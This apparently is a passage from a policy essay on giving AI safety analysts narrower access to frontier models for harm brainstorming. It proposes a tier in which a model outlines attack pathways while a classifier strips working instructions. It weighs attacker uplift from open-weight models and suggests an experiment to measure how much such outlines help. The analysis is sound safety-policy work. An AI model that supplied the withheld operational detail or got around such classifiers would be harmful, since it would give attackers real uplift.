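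A user's nationality can matter more than their credentials in determining access. Woodward and Rogoyski write that in June 2026 the US government required Anthropic to get a licence before providing its two most advanced models to any foreign person, including foreigners living in the United States. Anthropic couldn't quickly identify which users were foreign, so it disabled both models for everyone. Businesses and governments in allied countries lost access without warning. Anyone can now use a successor to one of these models, but an institute outside the United States has to plan for the possibility of losing access halfway through an evaluation.

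Woodward and Rogoyski recommend that such countries negotiate guarantees of access, pool resources with their neighbours, and keep open-weight models as a fallback. Open-weight models are more useful for harm brainstorming than the word "fallback" suggests, because the gap that the joint assessment measured was in carrying out attacks, not in listing them.

### A narrower form of access for brainstorming

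The analyst needs names and outlines, while a capability tester needs working code. A developer could therefore offer two kinds of access with different conditions, although access is all or nothing in most of these arguments.

| | Access for brainstorming | Access for capability testing |
|---|---|---|
| What the model may write | Names and outlines of pathways | Working instructions and code as well |
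| Tools and internet | None | Whatever the test requires |
| Main precaution | A classifier that removes working instructions, plus logging | An isolated environment, plus logging |
| Who could qualify | Any verified analyst, including one in a small team | Organisations that can contain the model |

Existing programmes don't seem to offer the first kind separately. Wybitul's framework would suit it fairly well because it classifies the model's output rather than the user's request, and a developer could make "working instructions" one of the categories. Models also refuse without a classifier, so the developer would have to train a version that discusses severe harms, but only in outline.

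If the classifier deletes a whole entry because one sentence is too specific, the most severe pathways will disappear from the list and the analyst will be no better off than when she started. It should instead keep the name of the pathway and mark the detail as withheld. She could then take that entry to an expert or to an evaluator with wider access.

Capability testers would still need the fuller version, but there could be few of them, and the developer could focus its vetting and containment on them.

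A good list also helps an attacker, since even a novice can ask an open-weight model for the missing code. In some parts of biology, the idea may be the hardest part, so the case for narrower access would fail there.

A developer could test how serious this is before offering a model with fewer refusals. Saebo and colleagues measured how much a partial demonstration of a software flaw helped an open-weight model build a full attack. The same experiment would work with outlines. The developer would give one group of models only the target and another group the target plus a pathway from the list, then compare their success to measure how much the outline helps an attacker.
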